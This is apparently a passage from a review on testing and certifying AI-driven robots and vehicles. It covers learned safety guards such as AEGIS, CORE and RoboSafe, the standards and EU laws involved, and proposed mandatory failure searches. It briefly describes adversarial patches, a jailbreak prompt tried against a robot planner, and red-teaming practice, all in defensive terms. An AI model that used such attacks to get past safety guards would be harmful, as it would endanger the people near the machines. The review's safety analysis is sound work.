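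Two-legged robots have a similar problem, because they fall over if they lose power in mid-step. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines an industrial humanoid behind a light curtain. The stopping time depends on the uncertified software that keeps the robot balanced and on where the robot is in its stride. The robot may also be walking towards the person. If it walks at 0.5 metres per second and takes 1.5 seconds to react and stop, the robot and the person could get 3.15 metres closer to each other before it stops.

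The study limits the robot's speed and route, and uses the longest measured stopping time. It does not claim PL e or SIL 3 for the complete robot. The longest measured time may not be the longest possible, so a failure search could look for the combination of posture, load and command that delays the stop most.

### When the guard does not see the danger

A barrier condition is only as reliable as the measurement of h. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *VLSA* with AEGIS, a guard for VLAs. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, first names the object that the robot is most likely to hit. A detector finds the object in the image, and depth cameras measure its position. The program then encloses the object and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids, and a barrier condition keeps the ellipsoids apart. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper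 cannot hit the object if the ellipsoids actually enclose both.

The guard was tested on the VLA π₀.₅ in 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target or in the robot's way. The robot avoided collisions in 17.1 percent of runs without the guard and 68.9 percent with it. The figure rose to 77.9 percent in a version where the guard and VLA controlled only the gripper's position, not its rotation. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the guard chose the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. Others involved parts of the arm that the guard didn't protect.

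*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) breaks down AEGIS's results on one group of tasks. The share of collision-free runs averages about 75 percent but ranges from 32 to 100 percent across the tasks. An assessor who saw only the average would not know that, with one arrangement of objects, the guard failed to prevent collisions in about two-thirds of runs.

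The guard can also push the VLA into situations that its training did not cover. Hu and colleagues observed robots rising unusually high to avoid an obstacle and then behaving erratically. The guard raised the overall success rate from 57.8 to 67.5 percent because robots knocked over fewer things, but success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent.

Yang and Wang tested a simpler monitor on a learned pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checked that the detector reported each pedestrian within 30 metres with high confidence in at least 90 percent of frames. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of them. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes. With so few scenes, however, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent,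 which would be far too high on a motorway.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. The car can't check that rule without independent evidence that the pedestrian is real. A monitor that relies on the detector's own output is therefore weak against an adversarial patch that causes a high-confidence mistake. A laser scanner would do better, because it can detect an object without classifying it.

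### Harm that depends on meaning

Some actions are dangerous only because of what the objects are. George Pappas says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. Barez (2026) writes in *AI robots can go rogue* that the kettle's tilt, flow and path can be the same in both cases. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026), which Pappas and Barez co-wrote, argues that AI-enabled robots need layered safeguards that take context into account.

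A separation guard would often prevent the scald, because it would stop the robot whenever the child came near. But it would also keep the robot from pouring a drink for anyone close by. It cannot prevent harm that comes later or without anyone nearby, such as when a robot turns on a microwave with a fork inside or leaves a stove on.

Barez and colleagues recommend explicit safety rules for the AI, checks at several stages of the system, and training data about safety. Rules and training alone are unlikely to satisfy a certifier. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that refusals learned in text do not always carry over to robot control. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which tests written rules for robots, the best result agrees with the desired judgement 84.3 percent of the time. Barez also recommends safety layers that work even when the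 AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

### Guards that interpret the scene

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a guard for robots that move around buildings and streets. A vision-language model writes rules from the camera image, such as staying away from the area around a wet-floor sign. A second network finds the sign in the image, and the program marks the area on a map with 20-centimetre cells. A barrier condition then keeps the robot out of that area.

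The team ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them the main controller headed for somewhere dangerous, such as an area behind a row of traffic cones. CORE prevented 93.3 percent of these violations and let the robot finish 96.6 percent of the safe tasks. A guard that only avoided obstacles prevented none, because the robot had room to drive between the cones. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6 percent of 30 trials.

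The vision-language model took 4.1 seconds on average to write its rules. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers about 4 metres in that time, and in some of the failures the correct rule came too late. Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that at least 90 percent of journeys will be safe, provided their estimate of how often the model detects a hazard is right. Under that guarantee, a robot making 100 journeys a day could still enter a dangerous area ten times a day.

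*RoboSafe* (2025) presents a guard for household robots that plan tasks with a language model. Before each action, a separate vision-language model lists the visible objects, looks up similar past situations and writes a short program that tests whether the action is dangerous. For example, the program might check for a metal fork before the robot turns on the microwave. The guard also tracks sequences of actions. If the robot turns on a stove, the guard can require it to turn the stove off within two steps, and insert that action if the robot doesn't take it.

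In a simulated home, three planning programs carried out 84 percent of hazardous instructions without a guard and 4.8 percent with a guard called RoboSafe. With RoboSafe, they completed 89 percent of harmless tasks, down from 96 percent without a guard. ThinkSafe, an earlier guard, allowed 7.6 percent of the hazardous instructions, but the programs completed only 24 percent of the harmless tasks with it, so an owner would probably switch it off. RoboSafe was much weaker on long tasks whose steps had to happen in a safe order, where only 37 percent of plans were safe, up from 10 percent without a guard.

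### Whether a learned guard needs its own certificate

If the guard is itself learned, the certification problem returns for every harm that only the guard can prevent. CORE let through 2 of 30 dangerous journeys. If these were ordinary demands on a safety function, the probability of failure would be about 7 percent, within the SIL 1 band. With so few trials, however, the true figure could be nearly 20 percent, which is outside that band. The trials also repeated only six dangerous tasks, so they are weak evidence about other situations, and a failure search aimed at the guard could produce a much higher failure rate. *RoboSafe* reports that its guard still allowed only 5.2 percent of hazardous instructions when they came with a prompt designed to defeat the planner's safety training, but that prompt came from earlier research and was not tuned against RoboSafe.

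RoboSafe's checks are easier to inspect than a network's weights, because an engineer can read the code. But the model writes new code for each action, so nobody can review it in advance. The guard also stores new checks in its memory if they run without errors, even though they could still be wrong. After a month of use, a robot's guard could differ from the one an assessor examined.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the guard's work between two gates. A decision gate rejects plans that are dangerous in context, and may use a learned model. An action gate limits the robot's movements, and every command must pass this final check before it reaches the motors. This position paper reports no experiments.

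The gates should not share training data or parameters with the model they check, because both might then make the same mistakes. Suppose a VLA attempts something dangerous on one command in 1,000 and the decision gate misses 5 percent of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous plan gets past the gate on one command in 20,000. If the wording that confuses the VLA always confuses the gate too, the rate is still one in 1,000. Kim and colleagues concede that independence is hard to ensure, since large models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data.

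Their example of a robot carrying a hot pan shows how the gates could work together. When a child walks in, the learned part recognises that the pan is hot, and the action gate keeps it 1 metre from the child, rather than the 0.3 metres it would use to avoid a collision. A simple rule might instead freeze the robot while it is still holding the pan. The distances are illustrative, and by the earlier calculation even 1 metre may be too little if the child runs.

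The default distance matters for certification because the learned part can be wrong. If the default is 0.3 metres, the extra protection is lost when the learned part fails to recognise the hot pan. If the default is the larger distance and the learned part can only increase it, its mistakes cannot weaken the certified protection, though they can still cause needless stops. However, the robot then has to treat every pan as hot, which will make it slow and awkward in a small kitchen.

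A developer can sometimes remove the need for such judgements by changing the equipment. If a drinks robot can only draw water from a dispenser with a certified temperature limit, no command or misread image can make it pour boiling water on a child.

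## What current standards and laws require

A certifier can require a developer to estimate a failure rate, prove a property or build a guard, but only if a standard, law or contract calls for it. Standards are voluntary unless a regulator or customer makes them compulsory. Laws are compulsory, but they usually state a goal and leave the method to standards.

A certifier needs to know whether each document is binding, whether it covers learned components, whether it requires a search for failures, and whether it specifies when the developer may stop searching. A few documents contain a number relevant to the last question, but none gives a general answer. ISO and IEC sell the full text of nearly all their standards and publish only the scope, contents list and introduction for free. EU and UN rules are free to read.

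### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is the main document on AI safety in road vehicles. It applies to AI in the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, a voluntary document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and extends ISO 21448, and it also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out. ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on perceiving the surroundings, so it does not cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO gives that controller as an example of what PAS 8800 covers. PAS 8800 also applies when the AI is itself a safety mechanism, so it covers learned guards.

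It doesn't cover hazard analysis, which the vehicle team does under other standards before passing safety requirements to the AI team. Hawkins follows this process for the stop-sign detector, starting with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. If the car may miss two signs in that distance and is likely to pass 500, it may miss 0.4 percent of them. The engineers then work out how many camera frames have to show a sign before the car responds, and finally arrive at the target of detecting the sign in 95 percent of frames.

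Hawkins also sets a target for false alarms. The detector must report no stop sign in more than 99 percent of the frames that don't contain one. At 30 frames a second, a detector that barely met this target would report a nonexistent sign about every three seconds. Other software in the car therefore has to filter out false detections, for instance by waiting until the detector reports the sign in several frames or by checking a map. An assessor can't judge either target without knowing what that software does.

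PAS 8800 relies on an assurance argument that the developer writes for each project, rather than on detailed risk limits. One clause covers the argument's context, the kinds of evidence it may use, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the result, and an annex gives an example structure. The developer also has to re-evaluate the argument while the vehicles are in use, and a separate subclause covers retraining and renewed approval. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends deriving safety requirements partly from functional insufficiencies found during operation.

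PAS 8800 is fairly clear about how to record a failure once somebody finds it. According to Hawkins, the AI team must document the AI system's known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space they affect. If the system meets its requirements for only some inputs, the team must report this to the vehicle team. A patch that defeats the stop-sign detector would be documented as an insufficiency, and the vehicle team would have to decide whether a map or another sensor could make up for the missed sign.

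The specification is much less definite about how to look for failures. Its verification clause covers component tests, integration, virtual and physical testing, and validation. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) describe it as "strictly non-prescriptive" about how developers carry out its requirements, but they still read it as requiring synthetic edge-case scenarios to expose gaps in the data and the model. They use "edge cases" to mean rare situations near the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD).

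Even on that reading, a developer could comply without a failure search by generating 10,000 strange scenes, running each once and never using a near miss to choose the next scene. By contrast, the program that Hodge and colleagues built uses each result to choose what to test next. One language model proposes a scene, a second criticises it, and a simulator runs the revised version. The program then either varies a scene that revealed a weakness or tries something new. It runs on a laptop, so cost would be a weak reason for a small company to omit such a search.

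A language model inside a vehicle could delay steering if it takes too long to respond. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines this problem and argues that the existing solutions in PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models. It also notes that PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers and users intend.

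ISO has marked the specification for revision and plans to replace it with a series of full international standards. It added two projects to its work programme on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any kind of AI, which later parts can refine for methods such as machine learning. ISO projects usually take two or three years from this stage, so developers will probably rely on the 2024 edition for some time. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), a companion report with worked examples, has been in preparation since June 2026.

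### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

PAS 8800 covers the AI inside a vehicle, while ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system, including its design, verification and validation. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists ISO/TS 5083 as a 2025 technical specification, so it is voluntary too, and its full text is also behind a paywall. Its Annex B applies PAS 8800 to automated driving. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems". Covering both subjects in one annex should make it less likely that the safety and security teams each assume the other is handling an attack such as a stop sign altered with an adversarial patch.

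UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, published by UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards organisation. It dates from 2020, with a third edition in 2023, and anyone who registers can read it free online. To comply, the developer must write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard has long lists of topics the case must address, including machine learning, but it does not prescribe a test method or a pass mark.

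UL 4600 is useful to a certifier mainly for its safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. If the developer claims that the car misses fewer than one stop sign in a million, and fleet data show that it misses one in 100,000, the developer has to correct the car or the argument. The indicators work well for failures that occur fairly often in use, but they would give no warning of an adversarial patch until people had begun to put it on signs.

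### UN, EU, US and Chinese rules on automated driving

WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, agreed the first global technical regulation on automated driving in June 2026. 人民网's *水平不能低于“老司机”？* (2026), a report on the *People's Daily* website, lists China, the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan as joint leaders of the work. Manufacturers will have to run a safety management system that authorities can audit, present a safety case, pass tests and report on vehicles in service. The vehicle should be at least as safe as one driven by a competent and careful human.

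The global regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. A country that votes for it must begin the process of adopting it into national law, which can take years. An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, is already binding in countries that apply it, but it covers only systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else.

Under a human benchmark, some failures found by deliberate search are easier to defend than others. Low sun dazzles people as well as cameras, so a developer could defend a car that sometimes misses a white trailer at sunset by showing that careful drivers miss it just as often. But people can still easily read a stop sign with patches on it, so a careful driver would stop. A car that drives on does worse than the benchmark in that situation, however rare it is, though the developer could still argue that the car is safer overall.

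The European Union has had its own binding rules for the type approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. An approval authority checks the manufacturer's safety concept and runs its own tests. The regulation also gives an unusually specific indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take about 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 vehicles driving day and night for a year, so manufacturers have to rely on simulation and argument for most of the evidence. The limit does not determine how long anyone must search for failures.

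In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, no federal standard tests how well an automated driving system drives. Some states, including California, require permits. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires companies to report certain crashes, and a functional insufficiency can count as a safety defect requiring a recall. In June 2024 Waymo recalled 672 robotaxis after one of them drove into a telephone pole in Phoenix. Nothing in the car was broken, but its software had rated the damage from hitting such an object too low. The regulator can therefore address a functional insufficiency, but usually after the vehicle is in service.

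China requires government permission for cars with Level 3 systems. In December 2025 it gave its first conditional approvals to two models, which may use the systems only on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing. It is also preparing a national standard on the safety of automated driving systems. 中国网's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026) reported a further round of consultation on the standard in June 2026.

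Chinese and American experts are also jointly leading work on a new international standard for AI safety in vehicles, and China's standards authority has approved the project. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), existing international standards offer only general principles, and the new one is meant to add measurable targets. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours as a key measure for automated driving. Engineers would divide that allowance among the AI subsystems and driving situations.

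If every incident were dangerous, one per 10,000 hours would be too many even for SIL 1. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would average one incident a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what counts as an incident, since a car that pulls over unnecessarily is far less dangerous than one that runs a stop sign. Testers can check the target, though, because a hundred cars driving continuously in representative conditions without an incident would provide enough evidence in less than two weeks.

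### ISO 10218, ISO 13482 and ISO 25785-1

The standard that applies to a robot depends mainly on where people will use it. ISO 10218, a voluntary standard for industrial robots, covers the robot itself in Part 1 and its integration into a workplace in Part 2. The 2025 editions absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066 and added cybersecurity requirements.

ISO 10218 mainly covers safety functions, such as a monitored stop, and how dependable they must be. It has no separate requirements for trained networks and does not require a search for failures. This approach suits an arm whose conventional safety functions can override a vision-language-action model (VLA), but it gives an assessor little help when the model can cause harm that those functions don't prevent, such as by dropping a mug of hot tea.

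Domestic robots come under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition, for personal care robots, is still current. Its draft replacement, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), will cover service robots in homes and businesses but not robots that carry people. National bodies finished commenting on the draft in November 2024. One catalogue gives 22 March 2026 as a publication date but marks the document as unpublished. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) still described it as awaiting final approval.

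Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fully covers a humanoid walking around a factory. BSI points out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving about and that ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that must actively balance. Therefore, no safety standard specifically covers robots that fall over when they lose power, although companies already use them.

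ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is supposed to fill this gap. ISO's own page lists it as a committee draft, although some accounts say it has been published. The committee is reviewing the text, and national bodies still have to vote on a later draft before publication. Le Fil Robotique also listed it as unpublished in September 2026 and found no announced publication date.

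The draft covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that need active control to stay upright. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls, as well as dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. A second part will cover integrating the robot into a particular workplace. The published scope includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which might cover a worker's careless command. The scope does not mention AI, so a developer who certifies a humanoid to this standard may still need another document for the network that controls it.

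The same humanoid could have to meet different standards in a factory and in a home. Le Fil Robotique therefore advises buyers to decide where the robot will work, what it will do and which people it will encounter before they talk to a manufacturer. Those decisions also define the operational design domain (ODD) and the operational profile.

In December 2026, China's industry ministry opened a consultation on proposals for nine compulsory standards for humanoid robots, including one each on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. 周 and 张 (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that the ethics standard would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot, obtain the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact and carry an unalterable identity code, which could help investigators trace an accident to a particular machine.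 The consultation is about whether to start these standards projects, so the requirements may change considerably.

*China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a broader draft guideline from the ministry, with a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what humanoids can do. A high capability grade would not be evidence of safety, as the RedVLA experiments showed.

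### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

If a type of machine has no AI standard of its own, its maker can turn to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469. It covers AI in any industry but, as a technical report, sets no requirements. The free preview shows sections closely related to the problem of found failures, on adversarial inputs, the absence of a prior specification, the limits of test coverage and supervising functions that keep a system within safe limits. An annex examines how far the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. The rest of the text is behind a paywall.

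TR 5469 sorts AI by what it does and by how well existing standards fit it. A learned component might carry out a safety function, affect safety indirectly or help engineers develop the product. Class I covers technology for which an existing functional safety standard is enough. A small network might qualify if engineers can check its complete behaviour, but a VLA would not. The classification helps a certifier explain why ordinary evidence is insufficient for a VLA, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

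ISO and IEC are turning the report into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements that an assessor can check, but its use is voluntary. BSI describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists. The series covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It also discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

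TS 22440 is not finished, so an assessor cannot yet certify a product against it. It began as a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* (2024). That project is listed as deleted in May 2024, but the work continues in separate parts. The committee's comment period on the part containing examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026), closed on 11 April 2026.

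### The ISO/IEC project on red teaming

ISO and IEC also have a project on red teaming, which is a deliberate search for failures. It is Part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* gives an overview of how to test AI systems, and other parts cover verification and validation, and systems that respond to prompts.

A common method for red teaming would help certifiers compare results. Today, one laboratory can report a 90 percent success rate after a single attempt at each command, and another can report the same rate after a hundred attempts. A standard could require both to state the number of attempts, what the tester knew about the system and how they judged success. But the series is about AI in general, so a safety standard for robots or vehicles would still have to require the search, and somebody would have to decide which results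 should prevent certification.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027 and binds anyone who sells machinery, including industrial robots, in the European Union. Manufacturers can usually declare conformity themselves, but an independent notified body must assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" and comes from machine learning. A machine with such a system built in also needs outside assessment, but only of that system.

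The requirement depends on what the learned component does. A network that detects people and stops an arm performs a safety function, so it can fall into this category. A VLA that only chooses the arm's movements normally does not, provided a conventional laser scanner can stop the arm. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers a practical reason to use a conventional safeguard. The manufacturer of the whole machine must still assess every hazard, including those the scanner can't prevent, such as the arm spilling a hot drink.

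The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning after the sale clearly qualifies. A network trained once and then frozen is harder to classify, because it cannot change in use but did learn its behaviour from data. If the term covers only networks that keep learning, the manufacturer of a frozen person detector could avoid assessment by a notified body. Most of the networks in which searches have found failures were frozen during the tests, so this narrow reading would exempt components of the same kind. A manufacturer who is unsure would do better to assume that the requirement applies.

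For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation also requires the risk assessment to consider how that behaviour could foreseeably develop after the sale. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, record data about safety-related decisions, and store the data for a year. The machines must also remain correctable at any time. The limit on movement fits the action gates and barrier conditions described earlier. The records would help investigators find out which wording or image preceded an accident.

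A separate requirement to protect against corruption applies to machinery in general. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify safety-critical software and data, protect them from accidental and deliberate corruption, and ensure that the machine collects evidence of interventions in its software. This requirement would cover an attack that alters camera images on their way to a robot's neural network, as in the ANNIE experiments.

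An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on an object, is a harder case because it changes no software or data. It fits better under the regulation's requirement that control systems withstand intended and unintended outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by other people to create a hazard. Once a patch has appeared in a research paper, a manufacturer will find it difficult to call a similar attack unforeseeable. The regulation does not specify how many patches the manufacturer should try.

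Manufacturers normally meet a general duty like this by following harmonised standards, which bring a presumption of conformity. Le Fil Robotique reports that no harmonised standard yet fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid. The manufacturer of such a robot will have to justify each choice directly against the regulation, and two notified bodies could reasonably expect different amounts of searching for failures.

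### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes closest to legally requiring robustness to failures found by search. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs outside assessment under the law covering that product. A learned person detector that needs assessment by a notified body under the Machinery Regulation would therefore be high-risk. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes vehicle rules.

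Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Robustness includes resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity includes measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make the model fail. If a robot fails to detect a worker because of dirt on the worker's jacket, the failure comes under robustness, but if the cause is an adversarial pattern on the jacket, it comes under cybersecurity. The developer has to deal with both, so the division between safety and security teams matters less than it does under the automotive standards.

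The Act also requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance. It sets no thresholds itself and does not expressly require a failure search. The draft European standard prEN 18282 includes a clause on adversarial testing and would go further than the Act on cybersecurity, but manufacturers can't yet use it to gain a presumption of conformity.

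The AI Act's timetable for machinery has changed since the Act was adopted. The original date for AI in products such as machines was 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's duties apply before either date, and Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that the adjustments to the AI Act's timetable do not delay them. Manufacturers' associations had lobbied to have AI in machinery regulated through the Machinery Regulation alone, so a manufacturer should check how the amended Act treats machinery as well as when it applies.

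### The documents compared

In the table, "open" means that the developer has to choose and justify the amount of searching.

| Document | Status | Binding? | Covers learned components? | Requires a failure search? | How much is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024, revision planned | No | Yes | Edge cases, on one reading | Open |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Published 2025 | No | Yes, in Annex B | No set method | Open |
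| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | No | Yes | No set method | Open |
| UN global regulation | Agreed June 2026 | Through national law | As part of the vehicle | No set method | Careful human driver as benchmark |
| EU 2022/1426 | In force | Yes | As part of the vehicle | No set method | Indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |
| US federal rules | In force | Yes | Through recalls | No | No figure |
| Chinese driving standard | Draft, June 2026 | Not yet | As part of the vehicle | Not settled | Not settled |
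| ISO 10218 | Published 2025 | No | Not specifically | No | No figure |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition current, revision unpublished | No | Not specifically | No | No figure |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | No | Not mentioned in its scope | Not settled | Not settled |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | No | Yes | No, guidance only | Open |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | No | Yes | Not settled | Not settled |
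| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Project | No | Yes | Red teaming is its subject | Not settled |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies 20 January 2027 | Yes | Yes, if they perform safety functions | Not expressly | Open |
| EU AI Act | In force, machinery dates revised | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | Provider sets thresholds |

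## Proposed changes to testing and certification

Most current standards and laws leave the developer to decide how hard to search for failures and when to stop. Researchers and standards bodies have suggested ways to narrow that choice. A certifier could require developers to search for failures, declare the search plan in advance, use independent searchers, analyze safety and security together, and search again after each update. It could also base acceptance on the severity and likelihood of failures. Most of these ideas are research methods or recommendations rather than draft clauses, so what they would require of a manufacturer is partly open to interpretation.

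### Roadmaps for embodied AI

Embodied AI is AI that acts through a physical machine such as a robot or a car. The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), by the American standards organisation ASTM International and the government agency Enterprise Singapore, grew out of a workshop where more than 140 industry representatives described obstacles to using embodied AI. The two organisations found gaps in the standards for data governance, safety and reliability, workplace safety, interoperability, and certification.

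Their main criticism of certification is that a one-time certificate doesn't suit a machine whose software changes after the sale. They recommend repeating certification throughout the product's life and limiting each certificate to a specific use, such as in a hospital ward. They also suggest a five-level scale running from ad hoc testing to formal mathematical verification. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) could not yet reach the top level if that required verifying the whole model.

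The white paper is an invitation to collaborate, so it sets no pass marks. It states that an AI system that is 95 percent accurate in the laboratory often drops to 60 percent in the field, but cites no study for those figures. In June 2026, ASTM set up F50, a committee on AI in manufacturing, to develop test methods for the gaps. Its first talks with Singapore will probably focus on data.

In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando, a researcher at Panasonic, asks standards bodies to define audit logs, safety cases for model updates and common benchmark methods. Ando wants developers to be running regression tests on every model update by 2030. The roadmap also proposes that a vision-language-action model send the robot a structured proposal instead of a direct command. Each proposal would include limits on speed and force, an expiry time, a fallback and an identifier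 linked to the model version. After an accident, investigators could use the identifier to replay the proposal and add it to later tests.

Neither roadmap specifies how much searching a manufacturer must do.

### A compulsory failure search

The search program by Hodge and colleagues shows what a compulsory search might involve. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The program generated 512 scenes and ran each one 50 times, because the robot's choices are partly random. It produced similar scenes if the robot completed 45 runs or fewer, collided more than 24 times or reached less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, and different scenes otherwise.

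The robot completed about 80 percent of its runs in scenes from two random generators, and a smaller share in scenes from the search. The worst scene had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In 50 runs there, the robot collided 89 times and ran out of time in 15.

Under a clause based on this method, a manufacturer would have to connect each result to the assurance case. Hodge and colleagues start with the claim that the robot avoids collisions, divide it into smaller claims, and attach the scenes, scores and collision records as evidence. A hazard report then links each group of failures to a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency. For example, obstacles around a tile can force the robot to reverse, and it hits things because it has no rear-facing sensor. An assessor can trace the collisions to that cause and ask whether the engineers added a sensor or stopped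 the robot from reversing.

Car makers can already fit such results into ISO 21448, because Hodge and colleagues map them to its clauses on triggering conditions, verification and validation. Robot makers would need a robot standard to adopt similar clauses. Those clauses would also have to require better records than the prototype produced. The team did not keep the simulator's replay logs, which took up too much disk space, so nobody can see exactly what the robot did before each collision.

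A compulsory search could make a product less safe if it replaced ordinary testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared random testing with testing divided among chosen scenarios, and found that neither always leads to a safer vehicle. An invented example shows why. Suppose a delivery robot has a flaw that makes it fail in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and only at road crossings, which make up half its work. A developer who runs 3,000 random tests has a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw. If the developer instead divides the tests equally among 30 kinds of situation, one of which is crossings, only 100 tests take place there, and the chance falls to 18 percent.

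If the robot instead always fails in hail, which makes up 1 in 10,000 situations, the random tests have a 26 percent chance of finding the flaw. The divided tests are certain to find it if hail is one of the 30 kinds.

Hodge and colleagues similarly recommend using both their program and random generators. Their program usually chose the largest permitted number of tiles and obstacles, so it covered less of the search space than the random generators did. A sensible clause would therefore require a search in addition to random tests.

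### A search plan declared in advance

A second possible clause would require the developer to record the search space, the budget and the stopping rule before starting a search. Without that record, an assessor learns very little from a report that a week of searching found no failures, because the search may have covered only easy scenes, or the developer may have stopped it just before it reached the difficult ones.

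The search space is hard to declare accurately. Hodge and colleagues told their language models to place between 1 and 10 movable obstacles in each scene, but some scenes contained more. They suggest adding an automatic check on the number of obstacles. The search also used obstacles up to three times as large as those in the robot's training. An assessor would need to know whether the operational design domain (ODD) includes obstacles that large. If it doesn't, some of the failures may lie outside the conditions the certificate is meant to cover.

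The budget can be a fixed number of runs, as it was in this experiment. That makes two methods easy to compare but gives no reason to think the search is complete. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for testing driving software in simulators that are themselves learned, would let a search stop only when three things have happened over a recent series of runs:

- The runs have added little new coverage.
- They have revealed few new kinds of failure.
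- The uncertainty in the estimated failure rate is small.

The tester must also have covered every required type of scene and kept simulator errors below a set limit. *WM-Cov* leaves the numbers to the tester. If a developer allows an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points, about 3,000 runs without a failure would be enough by the 3/n rule. That figure would apply to actual use only if the runs followed the operational profile.

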